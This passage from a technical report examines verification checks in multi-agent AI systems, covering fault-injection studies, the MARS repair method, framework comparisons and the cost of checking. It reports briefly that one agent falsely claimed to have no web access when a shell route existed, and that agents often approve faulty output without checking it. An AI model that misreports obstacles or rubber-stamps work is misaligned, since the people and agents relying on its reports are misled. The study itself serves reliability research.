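| Model | Failed runs with a wrong check | Successful runs with a wrong check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
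| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Wrong checks are linked to failed runs partly by definition. A check is wrong when the agent approves faulty output, and failed runs usually contain faulty output to approve. Task difficulty can also produce the link, because a hard task makes both the work and the check more likely to go wrong. A wrong check doesn't always ruin the result, since half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained one. Cemri and colleagues also found verification flaws in successful runs.

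Deliberately inserting a fault gives better evidence about causes. In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with successful runs and fixed the agents' random choices so the runs would repeat. They then used another model to introduce one or more of Cemri's 14 failure types by changing what an agent read or wrote. This produced 9,533 failed runs with known faults.

These runs show that such faults can cause failure, but not how often they do. Kong and colleagues were building training data for programs that locate errors, so they kept only the runs that failed after the change. To estimate the effect of skipping a check, they would also need to count the runs that still succeeded after the change.

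Newer agents still often skip checks. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or companies and could not see each other's files. The agents included Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. No agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although some redid calculations.

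In one case, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a shell script. Other agents can accept such a false report and stop trying. If the shop's agent relied on a delivery company's agent for the delivery date, the shop's program would have to look up the date itself, because the model probably wouldn't.

### Adding a check while keeping the model

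To measure what a check contributes, researchers have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without it. Cemri and colleagues tried this with ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company. A version with added checks solved 13 of 32 programming tasks (40.6%), compared with 8 (25.0%) for the original. Even if the new version solved all 8 of the tasks that the original had solved, a split of five gains to no losses would arise by chance about one time in 16. The new version also let the agents revise their work more often, which may explain some of the gain.

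In AG2, another multi-agent framework, adding an agent to verify the work brought no significant improvement with GPT-4.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, provide a larger comparison. Their method, MARS, repairs failed runs on Microsoft's agent framework, which they set up to save the state after every step:

1. A model judge compares the record of the run with 14 failure patterns based on Cemri's. It writes a diagnosis and scores the progress from 0 to 1.
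2. Another model reviews the diagnosis. It can return the run to the step before the error, continue with advice on what to fix, or continue without advice.
3. The agents run for a limited number of steps, and the judge scores the result.
4. MARS repeats this from the most promising states until it finds an answer it considers good enough or reaches its search limit.

The judge gives a run the full score only if the run finishes, the judge detects no failure, the answer is based on data from tools, and the judge reaches the same answer from that data.

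Lu and Zhang compared MARS with simpler repair methods on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and other tools:

| Model | Before repair | One line of revisions after written criticism | Repeated reasoning and revision | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.6% | 29.7% | 37.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.5% | 17.6% | 24.8% | 33.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 14.5% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 32.1% |
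| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.8% | 43.6% | 52.1% | 60.0% |

The differences between repair methods are more informative than the gains over the first column, because all three methods received extra attempts and none simply reran the task without criticism. In further tests, the failure patterns and the diagnosis were both important to MARS's lead.

The researchers also used the correct answers to select the failed runs, which gave every method a large advantage. For GPT-5.4-mini, MARS repaired 40 of 106 failures and was never applied to the 59 runs that were already correct. In live use, a judge would have to find the failures first. If it missed 40% of them, and the missed failures were as easy to repair as the rest, the gain would fall from 40 tasks to 24. If it also sent back 12 of the correct runs and the repair broke half of them, the gain would fall to 18.

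MARS would also be risky for refunds, because returning to an earlier step restores the agent's memory and saved state but not the outside world. The agent could lose its record of a refund the customer has already received and issue it again.

The comparisons in earlier sections used tasks closer to the shop's. In ToolGate, checking results mattered more than checking preconditions. Checking before a retry barely helped the strongest models in Li's tests.

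### What comparisons between frameworks can show

Comparing whole frameworks gives weaker evidence about checks, since frameworks differ in many other ways. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven frameworks write software, find security flaws and repair bugs. It recorded how often agents succeeded and how often they corrected themselves.

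| Framework | Relevant differences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentOrchestra | Several agents and a planner | The longest series of corrections |
| OpenHands | One agent that chooses its tools and can use extra computation | The most balanced results in writing software |
| GPTSwarm | No planner, no choice of tools and no extra computation | The best at finding security flaws, with 77% accuracy, and the cheapest |

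Frameworks that made more corrections did not consistently get better results. This doesn't show that correction is useless, because a framework that makes more mistakes also has more to correct. The frameworks also differed in how they planned, stored information and chose tools. A developer who wants to know whether a check helps will learn more by running one framework with and without it than by comparing two different frameworks.

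### The price of a more reliable result

In the three-attempt example, the agent needs 1.35 attempts per task on average, and the program checks each one. Suppose an attempt costs $0.10 and takes 30 seconds, and a check costs $0.05 and takes 10 seconds:

| | No check | Check, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average computing cost | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Average time | 30 seconds | 54 seconds |
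| Longest time | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Wrong results per 1,000 tasks | 300 | 81 |
| Tasks left for a person, per 1,000 | 0 | 21 |

The check prevents 219 wrong results per 1,000 tasks for about $103 in extra computing, or $0.47 each. If an employee costs $5 per unfinished task, the 21 handoffs add another $104, which doubles the cost to $0.94 per wrong result prevented. That is very little to prevent a wrong $149 refund, but it may be too much to prevent a slightly poor product suggestion. About one customer in 13 waits two minutes because the task needs a third attempt.

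The money and time needed for checking vary widely. JevAct's small decision model cost a fraction of a cent per airline task, whereas Sun and colleagues' verifier took tens of minutes to certify a single command-line task. Reported comparisons can also hide how much overhead a check adds. MARS used only 5.6% more tokens than the other repair method that used the fewest, but that comparison leaves out the option of no repair.

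Measuring the benefit also costs money, because pass^k requires several runs of every task. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), one run of a general-purpose agent through 50 airline tasks cost $180.49 with Claude Opus 4.1, so four runs would have cost about $720. The same agent cost $17.85 per run with GPT-4.1, but it solved 16% of the tasks, compared with 54% with Opus. A shop can reduce this cost by repeating only the tasks that matter most, such as refunds close to the limits of its policy.

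### When checking makes an agent worse

False rejects compound over several steps, just as errors do. GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected about 66% of valid actions when it judged Saeidi and colleagues' customer-service agent. If false rejects were independent, an agent that took five correct actions would have all five accepted less than 1% of the time at that rate, 44% of the time at a false reject rate of 15%, and 95% of the time at a rate of 1%.

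An objection can also lead the agent to replace a correct refund with a wrong one, or to spend so long on revisions that it never finishes. This helps explain why the agent solved fewer tasks in a single run with GPT-4.1 as the judge than with no judge. Rules can cause similar failures, as AgentSpec did in some of the safe robot tasks.

A check that once helped can also become a burden when the agent improves. Take the earlier check, with *a* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.2, and raise the agent's own success rate from 70% to 98%:

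| | Agent right 70% of the time | Agent right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted work that is right | 92% | 99.6% |
| Rejected work that was right | 13% | 75% |
| Tasks that end right with one attempt | 66.5% | 93.1% |
| Tasks that end right with up to three attempts | 89.8% | 99.5% |

With the better agent, three-quarters of the rejections are mistakes. If a rejection ends the task, the check lowers success from 98% to 93.1%. If the agent can safely try again, success rises to 99.5%, provided the attempts are independent and the objections don't mislead the agent. The shop might still keep such a check for large refunds, where a wrong payment does much more harm than a delay, and drop it for routine replies.
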